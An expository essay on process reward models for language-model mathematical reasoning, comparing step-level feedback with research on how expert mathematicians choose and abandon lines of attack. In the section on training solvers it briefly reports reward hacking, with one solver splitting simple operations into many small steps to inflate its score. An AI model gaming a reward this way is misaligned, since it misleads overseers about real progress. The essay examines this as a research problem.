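# Can process supervision capture mathematicians' judgement about promising lines of attack?

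## Correct steps, useful steps and promising steps

Process supervision trains AI systems to reason by giving them feedback on each step of a solution, either from people or from another AI system. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. Researchers have studied both mainly on mathematics problems, because a program can check the answer and a reader can check the working line by line.

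Mathematicians working on a problem have to decide which line of attack to try and when to drop it. They might try factoring the given numbers, for example, or looking for a counterexample. A line of attack can be a bad choice even if every step in it is correct. Its promise is how likely it is to lead to a solution, for a given solver with a given amount of effort left. It is an open question whether feedback on steps can teach a machine to judge promise.

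### Solutions in steps, and the models that score them

The solver is a large language model (technical papers call it the policy or the generator). It writes a solution one small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on the problem and everything written so far. Giving feedback on steps requires dividing this text into steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Their solver put each step on a new line, with the answer on the last. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a version of GPT-4 to use the same layout in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the OpenAI study behind the widely used PRM800K set of human step labels.

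Splitting a solution into steps at line breaks is a convenience. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that the field has no principled way of telling where one thought ends and the next begins. This matters for judging approaches because a mathematical idea may need three or four lines before anyone can see what it is good for, and each line gets its own score.

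The scores come from a reward model, a second model that takes in a problem and some reasoning and returns a number for the quality of the reasoning. It is often a language model too. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the general definition. An outcome reward model gives a whole solution one score, while a process reward model (PRM) scores every step, given the problem and the steps before it.

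The two models learn from different labels. Uesato and colleagues trained their outcome model by giving every step of a solution the same label, "correct" if the final answer matched the reference and "incorrect" if it did not. For the PRM, they asked people to find the first step with a major mistake. Every step before that one counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. A solver that seeks high scores from the outcome model will therefore favour steps that tend to end in a right answer, while one that seeks high scores from the PRM will favour steps that are probably free of mistakes.

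If a twelve-line solution goes wrong in line eight, an outcome label records only that the solution failed, while a process label records that the first seven lines were sound and the eighth was not. Lightman and colleagues think this explains why their PRM did so well, since most sampled solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere and another failure label adds little information.

Outcome labels also accept solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. On grade-school word problems, Uesato and colleagues found that a solver trained only on final answers and one trained to imitate human-written solutions had similar error rates, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among the solutions with right answers, human raters found faulty reasoning in 19.8% for the first solver and 11.4% for the second. These two figures are rough because the raters disagreed a good deal. The team's best system,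 which added a reward model to the imitation of human solutions, reduced the rate of faulty reasoning among correct answers to 3.4%, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier work. The gap between answer and reasoning is wider on harder problems. Lee and Hockenmaier's *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) cites a benchmark of olympiad-level problems on which 51.8% of the solutions with correct answers had an error in the working. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that a test based only on answers cannot separate sound intermediate steps from shortcuts.

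### Choosing solutions and training solvers

Researchers use PRMs in two main ways. One is best-of-N selection, in which the solver writes N solutions to the same problem, the PRM scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by the probability that every step is correct, computed by multiplying the step probabilities. Ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60, and twenty give about 0.36, so the rule slightly favours shorter solutions. With 1,860 samples per problem, their PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of a set of 500 competition problems. On recent examination questions from physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics contests, with 100 samples each, it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for their outcome model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. Solvers have become far stronger since these 2023 results, but the comparison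 established that step labels could produce a better selector than outcome labels.

Unlike selection, reinforcement learning changes the solver. The solver writes solutions, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the solver more likely to produce text like the high-scoring solutions. Under outcome supervision, the reward can be as simple as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A process reward, in the form given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adds up a score for each step. According to the same textbook, outcome rewards are easy to obtain wherever a program can check answers, but they are sparse. Process rewards are denser, but they take more work to collect and are easier to exploit if the designers specify them badly.

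In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a solver using a PRM as the only source of reward. The solver averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for the same starting model trained by checking answers. However, the reward in the best-performing version was a single verdict that the PRM produced after checking the steps, and it did not include the step scores. Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that PRMs are often better than outcome models for selecting solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, partly because of reward hacking.

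Reward hacking means raising a reward model's score without improving what the score was meant to measure. For instance, one solver that Rahman and colleagues trained split simple operations into many small steps, which raised the share of its steps that counted as correct.

### Simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°

One problem in the appendix to *Let's Verify Step by Step* is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which needs only school trigonometry. The solver got it right in 0.1% of attempts. Lightman and colleagues explain that "it is hard to choose which identities are actually helpful".

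The solution that worked starts by writing the tangent as sine over cosine and putting everything over cos 100°. It turns 4 sin 100° cos 100° into 2 sin 200° with the double-angle identity, sin 2θ = 2 sin θ cos θ, and then replaces the large angles by small ones. That leaves

(2 sin 20° − cos 10°) / sin 10°.

Any number of identities apply at this point. A solver could, for example, use the double-angle identity once more and write sin 20° as 2 sin 10° cos 10°. This is perfectly legal, and the expression becomes

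4 cos 10° − cos 10° / sin 10°.

But cos 10° equals sin 100°, and −cos 10° / sin 10° equals tan 100°, so the solver is back at the original problem in different notation. It has made no mistakes, so someone who checked only for errors would pass every line.

The successful solution instead writes 20° as 30° − 10°. The difference identity gives sin 20° = sin 30° cos 10° − cos 30° sin 10° = ½ cos 10° − (√3/2) sin 10°, so 2 sin 20° = cos 10° − √3 sin 10°. After substituting this into the numerator, the cos 10° terms cancel, and dividing out sin 10° leaves −√3.

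There was reason to try this substitution before anyone knew it would work, because the sine and cosine of 30° have simple exact values and 10° is already the other angle in the expression. The result was bound to contain only multiples of sin 10° and cos 10°, but only the calculation could show whether the cosines would cancel. Another method is to square the expression and use the triple-angle formula for sine, with 30° as three times 10°. After some algebra the square comes to 3, and since the expression is negative, it must be −√3.

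Picking out a correct solution took a different skill from writing one. At a success rate of 0.1%, a pool of 1,860 samples holds about two correct solutions, and the PRM ranked a correct one first. (Lightman and colleagues chose this example to show the PRM at its best.) To rank a correct solution first, a PRM only has to detect mistakes, because any solution that ends in a wrong value contains one. A solver with one attempt at (2 sin 20° − cos 10°) / sin 10° has to choose an identity before seeing the result.

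### Three properties of a step

A step is correct if it is true and follows from what came before. It is useful if it moves the solution forward. Lee and Hockenmaier call these properties validity and utility, and stress that neither implies the other. The circular step above is valid but has no use, while a faulty argument can still reach the right answer. Lightman and colleagues made the same distinction in their instructions to labellers. A reasonable, correct and easily checked step was "positive" only if it also made progress towards the solution, and otherwise "neutral".

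The gap between a step's correctness and its usefulness can be measured, at least roughly. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort the steps of a solver's work into useful, mechanical, redundant, mistaken, and "reversion", which means backing away from correct reasoning. About 55% of the steps were useful before training. Reinforcement learning on final answers alone raised the solver's average accuracy from 40.5% to 55.8%, but the useful share rose only to 57%. The useful category seems fairly reliable, since two experts with doctoral-level training sorted some 1,250 steps into useful and not useful and agreed on 90% of them.

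Those experts, like the language model, were looking at finished solutions. A step's promise depends on what a solver can expect beforehand, so a step can open a line of attack worth trying even if that line later fails. For example, when deciding whether n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n, it is sensible to look for a counterexample first, since small cases take seconds to check and a single counterexample would disprove the claim. The values for n from 1 to 5 are 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all divisible by 6. The search fails because the claim is true, and the proof doesn't need any of this arithmetic. A line of attack with a one in three chance of success may be the best one available, even though it will usually fail.

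Labels for correctness and usefulness are often poorly suited to such failures. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to count as a major mistake any false statement, and also any step that the solver would have to undo to reach the solution. A sensible approach that reaches a dead end can thus get the same label as an arithmetic slip. Lee and Hockenmaier see a related problem in the long reasoning traces that newer models write before answering, where a wrong step that the model later corrects scores low on validity and utility, though the correction may be exactly what a good problem solver would do. In *SCOPE-RL* the penalty for reversion applies only where the backtracking was unnecessary. That rule is fair, but applying it still requires someone to judge whether the abandoned line was promising.

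Usefulness also has more than one meaning. It can mean agreement with a known solution, in which case the squaring method for tan 100° + 4 sin 100° would get no credit if the reference solution used 30° − 10°. It can also mean the solver's chance of reaching the right answer from the current step, which researchers estimate by having it finish the solution many times. This second meaning is much closer to promise. It also makes the score depend on the solver. For example, *Rewarding Progress* (2024), which argues that step rewards should measure progress, observes that a language model may need trivial or repetitive steps to reach an answer. Much of the research on PRMs does not distinguish these meanings, and Lee and Hockenmaier say that researchers commonly train a PRM on labels for one property and test it on the other.

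Step-level feedback could teach a solver to recognise correct steps, useful steps or promising ones. If a solver trained on such feedback seems to choose its approaches well, there are two possible explanations. It may have learned to estimate which lines of attack will succeed, in which case it would also make better choices on problems unlike those in its training. Or it may have learned only to imitate how productive reasoning reads, for example by weighing options and announcing progress, while its choices are no better than before.

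The two can be hard to tell apart in a single piece of writing. In one failed solution that Lightman and colleagues print, the task is to factor x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4 as far as possible over the integers. The solver considers looking for rational roots but drops the idea because there would be many candidates to check and perhaps no root to find. There are only six candidates, and two of them, 1 and −1, are roots. The solver then reaches (x⁴ + 4)(x⁴ − 1) and writes "This looks promising". The step is promising, since another sampled solution uses the same factorisation to reach the right answer. But two lines later the solver wrongly treats x⁴ + 4 as a difference of squares, and the attempt fails. This solver had no training on step scores, so its mistakes and successes are not evidence for either explanation. But it gives a bad reason for dropping one approach and a good reason for pursuing another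 in the same assured tone.

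## How expert mathematicians choose and abandon lines of attack

Confident remarks about an approach are poor evidence that a person or a language model chooses approaches well. Researchers who study mathematicians have therefore mostly recorded people working on unfamiliar problems, from first reading the problem until they reach an answer or give up, and looked at how they spend the time.

In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Pólya described general strategies for solving problems, such as working backwards or looking for an analogy, and other mathematicians recognised their own habits in the book. Alan Schoenfeld came across the strategies in 1974 as a young mathematician. Selden and Selden, who surveyed research on problem solving for the Mathematical Association of America, report that colleagues who coached students for the Putnam competition told him the strategies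 were of little or no use. Much of this research began with that disappointment. Schoenfeld tried to explain it, and a large part of his answer was what he called control, meaning a solver's decisions about which approaches to pursue, monitor and abandon.

### Twenty minutes on one problem

Schoenfeld (1981), in *Episodes and Executive Decisions in Mathematical Problem Solving*, tried to describe these "managerial" decisions in experts and novices, and their effect on success. He worked from recordings of people talking as they solved problems, and divided each one into episodes, which are stretches of work with a single function, such as exploring. The division records what the solver was trying to do and when that changed, not whether the mathematics was good.

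In *Learning to Think Mathematically*, a long review of the field, Schoenfeld (1992) plots such recordings as timelines. Each has six rows, for reading, analysing, exploring, planning, implementing and verifying, with the minutes along the bottom.

One time line shows two students working together for 20 minutes. They read the problem, quickly chose an approach and kept at it until the time ran out, despite clear signs that they were making no progress. Afterwards they could not say how the approach would have helped them. Schoenfeld had more than a hundred videotapes of college and high school students working on unfamiliar problems, and roughly 60% of the attempts followed this pattern. Teachers may rarely see it because routine exercises make it obvious which technique to use. For example, students taking a test on quadratic equations expect to use the quadratic formula.

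Another time line shows how a university mathematician worked on a difficult two-part problem. He spent more than half of his time making sense of the problem, and did not start carrying out a solution until he was sure of his direction. When he began working on the problem, he could readily recall fewer of the necessary facts and procedures than most of the students who tried it. He also had what Schoenfeld describes as enough bad ideas "to keep an army of problem solvers busy". But he dropped the unproductive ones and solved the problem, which the vast majority of the students failed to do.

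A third time line shows students who had taken Schoenfeld's problem-solving course. For about a third of class time, they worked in small groups while he walked around the room. At any moment he might ask what exactly they were doing, why, and how it would help. At first they had no answers. Later they began to discuss the answers before he came round, and by the end of the term this had become a habit.

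In their recording after the course, the pair began with an approach that rested on an unfounded assumption, which they noticed after a few minutes. Their second approach led them into complicated computations for eight and a half minutes, until one of them said, "Let's start all over and forget about this." They then found a solution quickly. After the course, fewer than 20% of attempts followed the old pattern of choosing quickly and never reconsidering, and students solved more problems. Better control cannot explain all of the improvement in problem solving, since the course also taught problem-solving strategies.

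These two students chose badly twice, and a fair judge would have given their opening moves low marks, but they did well to stop. Schoenfeld grants that success on unfamiliar problems depends a good deal on luck and prior knowledge, but says the students' control gave them the opportunity to succeed.

### Resources, heuristics, control and beliefs

Control is one of four factors in the framework Schoenfeld set out in *Mathematical Problem Solving* (1985). The others are resources (the facts and procedures a person knows), heuristics (strategies for making progress on unfamiliar problems) and beliefs about mathematics and about oneself. Schoenfeld (2013) explains in *Reflections on Problem Solving Theory and Practice* that he considered all four necessary for analysing why an attempt succeeds or fails, because any of them can be the main cause, and that he thought no fifth factor was needed.

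A person can know a heuristic without knowing how to use it. Schoenfeld's 1992 review illustrates this with Pólya's advice to examine special cases, which it applies to three problems. One is to find a formula for the sum of k/(k+1)! from k = 1 to n. Trying n = 1, 2 and 3 gives sums of 1/2, 5/6 and 23/24, which suggests the formula 1 − 1/(n+1)!.

In another problem, the solver reverses the order of a polynomial's coefficients and has to find how the roots of the new polynomial relate to the old ones. Working up through degrees n = 1, 2, 3 can be fruitless, since the general formulas for roots quickly become unwieldy. Picking a polynomial that factors easily works better. For example, (2x + 1)(x + 4)(3x − 2) has the roots −1/2, −4 and 2/3. The reversed polynomial has the roots −2, −1/4 and 3/2, which are their reciprocals.

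In the last problem, each term of a sequence is the average of the two before it, and the question is whether the sequence converges. The helpful special case starts with 0 and 1. It continues 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and approaches 2/3, which suggests what happens in general.

Schoenfeld concludes that "examining special cases" covers a family of strategies, and that one could find a dozen more. Students can learn the specific versions, but the general advice doesn't help them choose which one to use. A solver who says they will try some special cases has therefore shown very little judgement so far.

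Beliefs affect when people give up. In a questionnaire, Schoenfeld asked high school students how long a typical homework problem should take if they understood the material, and how long they would work on a problem before concluding that it was impossible. The average answers were 2.2 and 11.7 minutes. Someone who believes that a problem is impossible if they haven't solved it in about 12 minutes will drop a sound approach simply because the time is up. Students can thus give up on problems they could have solved or stick to an approach that isn't working, so neither more nor less persistence would be a good general rule for them.

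The framework shows where to look for the cause of a success or failure, but Schoenfeld says its most important limitation is that it did not explain how and why people make particular choices in the middle of a problem. His later book *How We Think* (2010) offers an explanation. It models decisions in unfamiliar circumstances as a form of subjective expected utility, in which a person is more likely to choose an option the higher its perceived value. However, the book's detailed case studies are about teaching mathematics, so applying the model to a mathematician choosing between two lines of attack is plausible but an extrapolation.

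### Two groups of mathematicians with doctorates

The contrast between students and a mathematician doesn't show whether control comes with mathematical training. Thomas DeFranco tested this by comparing mathematicians with each other, in a study published in 1996 and described by Selden and Selden. In a pilot with eight people with doctorates in mathematics, many neither solved the problems nor showed the control that Schoenfeld had attributed to experts.

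At Schoenfeld's suggestion, DeFranco tried again with two groups of eight. The members of group A had national or international reputations. Between them they had published 836 articles and received twelve honorary degrees, and they included presidents and vice-presidents of the American Mathematical Society and the Mathematical Association of America. The members of group B were professional mathematicians who had no such honours and had published 132 articles between them. All sixteen were men, to rule out differences between the sexes. Each worked on four problems, with as much time as he needed, while DeFranco observed and taped him.

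Group A solved 29 of its 32 problems (91%), and group B solved 7 of 32 (22%).

The problems did not require research mathematics. One was to prove that, in a triangle with sides a, b and c and opposite angles A, B and C, if a is less than the average of b and c, then A is less than the average of B and C.

A solver might naturally start from the fact that longer sides lie opposite larger angles. Since a is less than the average of b and c, it cannot be the longest side, so A cannot be the largest angle. This is correct but too weak to prove that A is less than the average of B and C. In a triangle with angles of 100°, 70° and 10°, the 70° angle is not the largest, yet it exceeds the average of the other two, which is 55°. An argument that uses only the order of the sides would also apply to this triangle, so it cannot prove the claim. A solver who sees this can abandon the whole line of attack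 at once.

It helps to restate the goal. The angles add up to 180°, so A is less than the average of B and C exactly when A is less than 60°, which means that cos A is greater than 1/2. By the law of cosines,

cos A = (b² + c² − a²) / 2bc.

Because a is less than (b + c)/2, the numerator is greater than b² + c² − (b + c)²/4, which equals (3b² + 3c² − 2bc)/4. Since b² + c² is at least 2bc, that expression is at least bc. So cos A is greater than 1/2, which completes the proof.

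Some mathematicians in both groups could not remember a fact they needed, such as the law of cosines, but Selden and Selden report that this held back only group B. A solver who forgets the law of cosines can derive it by dropping a perpendicular and using Pythagoras' theorem twice. The solver can also use the law of sines instead, which turns the condition into 2 sin A < sin B + sin C and also leads to a proof.

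DeFranco used Schoenfeld's framework to assess the control decisions in each attempt. Group A's decisions helped in 22 of its 32 attempts, sometimes by a meandering but sensible route. In 17 of its 32 attempts, group B avoided the wild goose chases of Schoenfeld's students but failed to make good use of what it knew. DeFranco classed the influence of group A's control as generally positive and that of group B's as neutral. By this standard, good control requires getting the most out of one's knowledge as well as avoiding disaster.

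He concluded that both groups were experts in mathematics but only group A were experts in problem solving. He wrote that university departments "train students in subject matter but not in problem solving skills".

The gap in success is too large to dismiss, but its cause is less certain. Group A had published about six times as much as group B and may well have known more, or known it in a more usable form. The evidence on forgotten facts makes it less likely that group B failed because it lacked particular facts, but group A's knowledge may still have been better connected.

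The control ratings do not match success perfectly either. Group A had 22 well-controlled attempts, but at least seven of its other ten attempts also produced solutions. Perhaps the solver already knew a method in some of these and had few decisions to make. Hindsight may also bias the ratings, because anyone who rates a complete recording hears how the attempt ended, and a detour sounds more meaningful when it leads to a proof.

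Group B's result is a warning to anyone collecting expert judgements as training data, because a doctorate and publications did not guarantee good decisions about what to try next, even on problems that needed little advanced mathematics.

### Evaluating an approach before trying it

A time line shows when a solver changed direction, but it shows less about approaches the solver rejected within a few seconds. In a 2005 study, 12 mathematicians described aloud what they were imagining as they worked on four tasks, which gave the researchers a closer view of these quick rejections.

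The researchers distinguished four phases. A mathematician makes sense of the problem (orienting), settles on an approach (planning), carries it out (executing) and examines the result (checking). The phases repeat in cycles, so the mathematician can return to planning if a check goes badly.

Within this process they noticed a smaller loop, in which the mathematicians would conjecture that an approach might work, play it out in their heads, and then accept or reject it. On the triangle problem, the conjecture might be that the order of the sides is enough to solve it. Playing this out shows that it can only prove that A is not the largest angle. The mathematician sees that this puts no useful limit on A and rejects the idea, perhaps before writing anything down.

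The mathematician in Schoenfeld's second time line fits this description well, although he took part in a different study. He commented aloud on the state of his solution throughout the session, and Schoenfeld marked each comment with a small triangle. After one comment, "I don't know exactly where to start here", he spent two minutes analysing the problem, which is an example of orienting. He avoided committing to an approach and did not start a related calculation just to have something to do.

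He planned by structured exploration, following up interesting leads and dropping those that did not seem productive. He then said that he needed only one particular technique to finish. To say this, he must have worked through the rest of the solution in his head and found a single gap. Executing the plan was then straightforward. His comments also show that he kept assessing his position along the way instead of leaving all of his checking for the end.

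A clean write-up of his solution would contain the final calculation and perhaps the idea behind it. It would leave out most of the session, including nearly everything that set him apart from the students.

Plans can also change in response to small details. Schoenfeld's 1992 review describes an experiment by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth (1979), who gave people a map of an imaginary town and more errands than they could finish in a day. While working out one errand, people sometimes noticed a constraint on a later one or thought of a different plan altogether, so they were not simply filling in the details of a general plan. A mathematician can likewise see a new constraint or a different approach when a routine calculation produces an unexpected cancellation. The best time to compare approaches may therefore be in the middle of carrying one out.

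The researchers who observed the 12 mathematicians attributed much of the quality of their evaluations to a large store of well-connected knowledge, along with heuristics and an ability to manage emotions. This is compatible with DeFranco's conclusion that knowledge of the subject is not enough, if connections matter more than the number of facts. Playing out an approach in one's head requires foreseeing what a technique will produce, and a person can know the law of cosines without thinking of it when a problem mentions the average of two angles. In that case, control is hard to separate from knowledge and is unlikely to be teachable as a separate skill. A teaching study with seventh-grade students, which Schoenfeld also reviews, found that control developed together with an understanding of the mathematical concepts.

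Emotions directly affect the decision to stop. Selden and Selden report that experts and novices have similar emotional reactions while solving problems, but that experts handle them better. Frustration at an impasse can lead one person to revise the strategy and another to retreat to a safe, familiar procedure. A solver may therefore drop an approach because they judge it unpromising or only because of their mood, and a transcript may look the same in both cases.

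Experts may also choose well because they recognise what kind of problem they are facing. There is good evidence for this in textbook physics. Selden and Selden cite a 1981 study in which students who had taken one mechanics course grouped problems by the objects in them, such as pulleys and levers, while advanced graduate students grouped them by principles such as the conservation of energy. If mathematicians choose approaches in this way, a training signal could simply reward a solver for correctly identifying the type of problem.

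In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Connecticut, *The nature of control in the problem-solving process*, McGivney-Burelle (1999) tested the idea on mathematicians with doctorates at research institutions. They thought aloud while solving four complex problems, two of which shared a deep structure and two of which looked alike on the surface. They also answered questions right after reading each problem and again after finishing it.

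In about half of the attempts, the mathematician failed to identify the correct deep structure. Identifying it had no statistically significant relationship with solving the problem or with efficient control, but the groups were small enough that a real effect could easily have been missed. None of the mathematicians noticed that two of the problems had the same structure, so they did not use similar techniques on both. These mathematicians often had to make decisions without having classified the problem correctly, so rewarding a solver for naming the type of problem would miss much of what they did.

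### Choosing a problem to work on for years

The recorded problems took minutes or perhaps hours, and someone else had chosen them. In research, choosing the problem is part of the work. Researchers who interviewed 13 tenured pure mathematicians planned to ask them how they start on a problem. The first four interviewees all turned the conversation to how they choose one, and the researchers added a question about this to the later interviews.

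The mathematicians wanted problems that interested them and others in their field, and on which they had some chance of making progress. One said that most problems are hopelessly difficult and many of the manageable ones are dull, so the skill lies in finding the few that are neither. Another felt that he had become much faster over 20 years at telling whether he could do anything with a problem.

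The mathematicians' estimates of promise depended on their own backgrounds. New problems usually grew out of their previous work, often because a familiar method seemed to fit. One mathematician had relied on the same main tool since his doctorate. He avoided certain kinds of work because he knew colleagues who were better at them, and he brought those colleagues in when a problem required it. He asked whether his group had a head start, and the answer to that differs between mathematicians.

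Abandoning a problem also worked differently over this span of time, because it was often only a pause. A problem could stay with the mathematicians for years, and a new method might bring them back to it. Several kept more than one problem going so that they could make progress on one while they waited for an idea on another. One had put a line of research on hold for a social reason: he and his collaborator liked it, but had trouble publishing a result.

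A line of attack can also be worth pursuing even if it is unlikely to solve the problem. One interviewee said that the methods developed along the way often matter more than the solution. Research mathematicians therefore weigh more than a line's promise, meaning its chance of leading to a solution. Promise accounts for much more of what matters in a competition or a recorded session, where the aim is to solve a fixed problem.

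These interviews record what mathematicians say about their choices, and nobody followed them for months to see what they did. Schoenfeld notes similar gaps in his early research, in which he chose the problems, the goals were fixed, the sessions were fairly short, and the participants had little contact with other people. Shaw (2020), in *Creative Problem-Solving in Mathematics*, observes that creativity research often borrows anecdotes from mathematicians but takes place mostly in the laboratory.

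The groups were also small, with 16 mathematicians in DeFranco's main study, 12 in the study of the four phases and 13 in the interviews. Observers had to interpret what they saw. Scott's (1994) detailed accounts of novices and experts investigating sums of consecutive whole numbers included control behaviour that "could be observed and inferred". Mathematicians thinking aloud may leave out the considerations that decided a choice. The broad contrast between monitoring an approach and blindly persisting with it appears in several studies and is fairly well supported. There is much less evidence about how a mathematician weighs one approach against another, and least of all about research that lasts for months.

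### What a training signal would have to carry

Step labels would need to contain at least four kinds of information to teach a process reward model the judgement seen in these studies.

- Comparison with approaches not taken. An approach is a good choice only relative to the alternatives, and most of the alternatives never appear in the solution. The step "use the order of the sides" in the triangle problem is correct and relevant. To see that it is a poor choice, a labeller has to know that restating the goal as A < 60° is available and leads much further.

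- Monitoring over time. The same kind of step can be sensible in the second minute and a mistake in the fifteenth. Schoenfeld's first pair of students went wrong by continuing, and there need not have been any single line at which a labeller could say that the error occurred. A useful signal would depend on how long the solver has pursued an approach, what it has produced and how much effort remains.

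- The decision to stop. Suppose a solver has 20 minutes left. A long calculation has a 40% chance of success if it gets all 20 minutes, and a 30% chance if it gets 15. A quick idea has only a 20% chance, but five minutes are enough to test it. If the two chances are independent, trying the quick idea first and then switching succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44, which beats the calculation alone. This plan works only if the solver really does switch after five minutes. The signal therefore has to give credit for abandoning an approach at the right time, and it must not treat the five minutes as a mistake when the quick idea fails.

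- Dependence on what the solver knows. The law of cosines makes one proof of the triangle problem short. A solver who cannot recall it may do better with the law of sines, and one who often slips in algebra may need a route with fewer calculations. An expert who labels a step as promising may mean that it is promising for an expert. The solver in training needs to know whether it could finish the argument itself, and that can change as training improves its skills.

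## How far expert judgement can be stated, agreed on and trusted

Using mathematicians' judgement as training labels assumes that they can express it, that they would mostly agree on the labels, and that the labels would be right. Researchers have tested all three assumptions, but rarely for judgements about which lines of attack are promising. Much of the evidence comes from related questions, such as whether a proof is valid or how close people feel they are to a solution.

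### Heuristics as instructions

Pólya's heuristics are the best-known attempt to put mathematicians' judgement into words, but advice such as "examine special cases" is too general to guide a novice.

Schoenfeld (1979), in *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance*, tested whether explicitly teaching strategies would help students solve problems. Seven science and mathematics students at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on the same 20 practice problems over two weeks and saw the same solutions. Schoenfeld also gave four of them, chosen at random, a list of five strategies: draw a diagram, look for an inductive argument if the problem contains a whole-number parameter, argue by contradiction or contrapositive, consider a similar problem with fewer variables, and set subgoals.

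One practice problem was to find the sum of 1/(k(k+1)) from k = 1 to n. All seven students read a solution in which the first few sums, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, suggest the formula n/(n+1), which is then proved by induction. The four trained students also had notes beside the solution telling them to calculate the values for small n because the problem contains a whole number n, then guess a formula from the pattern and verify it by induction.

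The students took a test of five problems before the practice and another afterwards, with up to 20 minutes per problem. The four trained students went from 4 to 13 complete solutions out of 20, while the other three stayed at 5 out of 15. Every trained student gained at least two solutions, and no other student gained more than one. If training had no effect, this would happen by chance once in 35 times, which is the strongest result possible with groups this small. But two of the trained students went from zero solutions to only two, and two of the untrained students finished with at least as many.

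The trained and untrained students differed most clearly on a problem about the number of subsets of a set with n elements. For n = 1, 2 and 3 there are 2, 4 and 8 subsets, which suggests 2ⁿ. All four trained students solved it and none of the untrained students did. The untrained students had seen four solutions that used this method, and could later quote some of the practice problems almost word for word, but none of them tried small values of n. Reading correct solutions had not taught them when to use the method. A language model trains on far more than 20 problems and may pick up what these students missed. Still, the result is a reason to label why a step makes sense as well as whether it is correct.

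Knowing a strategy did not ensure that a student would use it. One test problem was to prove that, for positive p, q, r and s,

(p² + 1)(q² + 1)(r² + 1)(s² + 1) / pqrs ≥ 16.

The left side is a product of four factors of the form (x² + 1)/x. Each factor is at least 2, because (x − 1)² is never negative, so the product is at least 16. One trained student knew how to reduce the number of variables and had the list in front of her, but she started on complicated algebra. She stopped only after five minutes, when she heard a reminder to look over her work and the list, and then chose the right strategy and solved the problem. Two untrained students, whose reminders did not mention a list, continued their algebra even after the third reminder. Being told to reconsider may not help much without an alternative to try.

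Training had no clear effect on proof by contradiction or on subgoals. Schoenfeld called his teaching of subgoals inadequate, because "subgoals" is a convenient label for a whole class of different skills. His two test problems for this strategy need different skills. One is to prove that the product of any three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by six, and the natural subgoals are to show that it is divisible by two and by three. In the other, ten people with an average income of $10,000 sit around a table, and each person's income is the average of their two neighbours' incomes. Practice on the first problem gives no hint of how to solve the second, which is to start with the person who has the highest income. Neither neighbour earns more, so both must earn the same, and repeating the argument around the table shows that everyone earns $10,000.

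Induction was easier to teach because it has a recognisable cue, the whole number n. An expert can state that kind of judgement as a rule that a labeller can apply as soon as the solver writes a step. Without such a cue, the label has to come from the expert's own sense of whether the step is leading anywhere.

### The sense of getting closer

Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, asked people working on problems to mark every 15 seconds, on a line from "cold" to "hot", how close they felt to a solution. They compared these ratings between routine problems, which people can solve step by step, and insight problems, which seem to depend on one sudden idea.

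In the larger experiment, the routine problems came from school algebra, such as factoring 16y² − 40yz + 25z². One of the insight problems is about water lilies that double in area every day and cover a lake after 60 days. On which day do they cover half of it? (The answer is day 59.)

In the last minute before a correct answer, warmth rose gradually on the algebra problems but hardly at all on the insight problems. Participants had ranked five problems of each type beforehand by how likely they thought they were to solve them. These rankings had a correlation with success of 0.40 for algebra problems but only 0.08 for insight problems, which was not significantly different from zero. Participants were overconfident about both types, expecting to solve 73% of the algebra problems but solving 55%, and expecting to solve 59% of the insight problems but solving 34%.

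The whole group's success rate on a problem was a better guide to whether a person would solve it than that person's own ranking of how promising the problems looked. The group's success rate correlated with individual success at 0.60 for algebra problems and 0.77 for insight problems.

People can feel they are making steady progress when they are heading for a wrong answer. Metcalfe and Wiebe describe an earlier experiment in which people's sense of being close to a solution tended to rise more gradually before wrong answers than before right ones.

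The participants were volunteers and psychology students, and the puzzles took only minutes. The pattern may also depend on the task. In a later experiment, 51 people tried to work out how magic tricks were done, and their warmth ratings did not differ between solutions they experienced as insights and other solutions.

If mathematicians resemble Metcalfe and Wiebe's participants, an expert could give useful scores during a routine calculation. But the scores would stay low in the minutes before a new idea, even for steps that lead to it. An expert who scored the same steps after seeing the solution would probably rate them higher. A reward model trained on scores given at the time would therefore learn to score steps differently from one trained on scores given in hindsight.

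Mathematicians' behaviour may change before they can report an insight. Tabatabaeian, O'bi and colleagues (2025), in *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians' sudden insights*, filmed mathematicians working alone at blackboards on Putnam competition problems. The main analysis covers six mathematicians who each worked on two problems and voiced a total of 24 sudden insights, with remarks such as "Oh I see!" A coder who did not know the hypothesis recorded every time a mathematician's attention shifted from one piece of writing or drawing to another.

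The team measured how unexpected each shift was by its surprisal,

h = −log₂ P,

where P is the probability of the shift, estimated from the mathematician's behaviour over the previous 60 seconds. A shift with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. One mathematician had drawn a line to represent an interval, and she usually turned from it to a nearby list of numbers, with an average surprisal of 1.2. About 30 seconds before an insight, she turned from the line to a triangle on the opposite side of the board. This had a surprisal of 3.16, or a probability of about 11%.

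Surprisal averaged 1.23 just before an insight and 1.07 away from insights, and the rise began more than two minutes before the mathematician spoke. The difference is small, since these averages correspond to probabilities of about 43% and 48%. But it is unlikely to be due to chance, because the researchers rarely saw such a large rise when they shuffled the shifts within each session 500 times.

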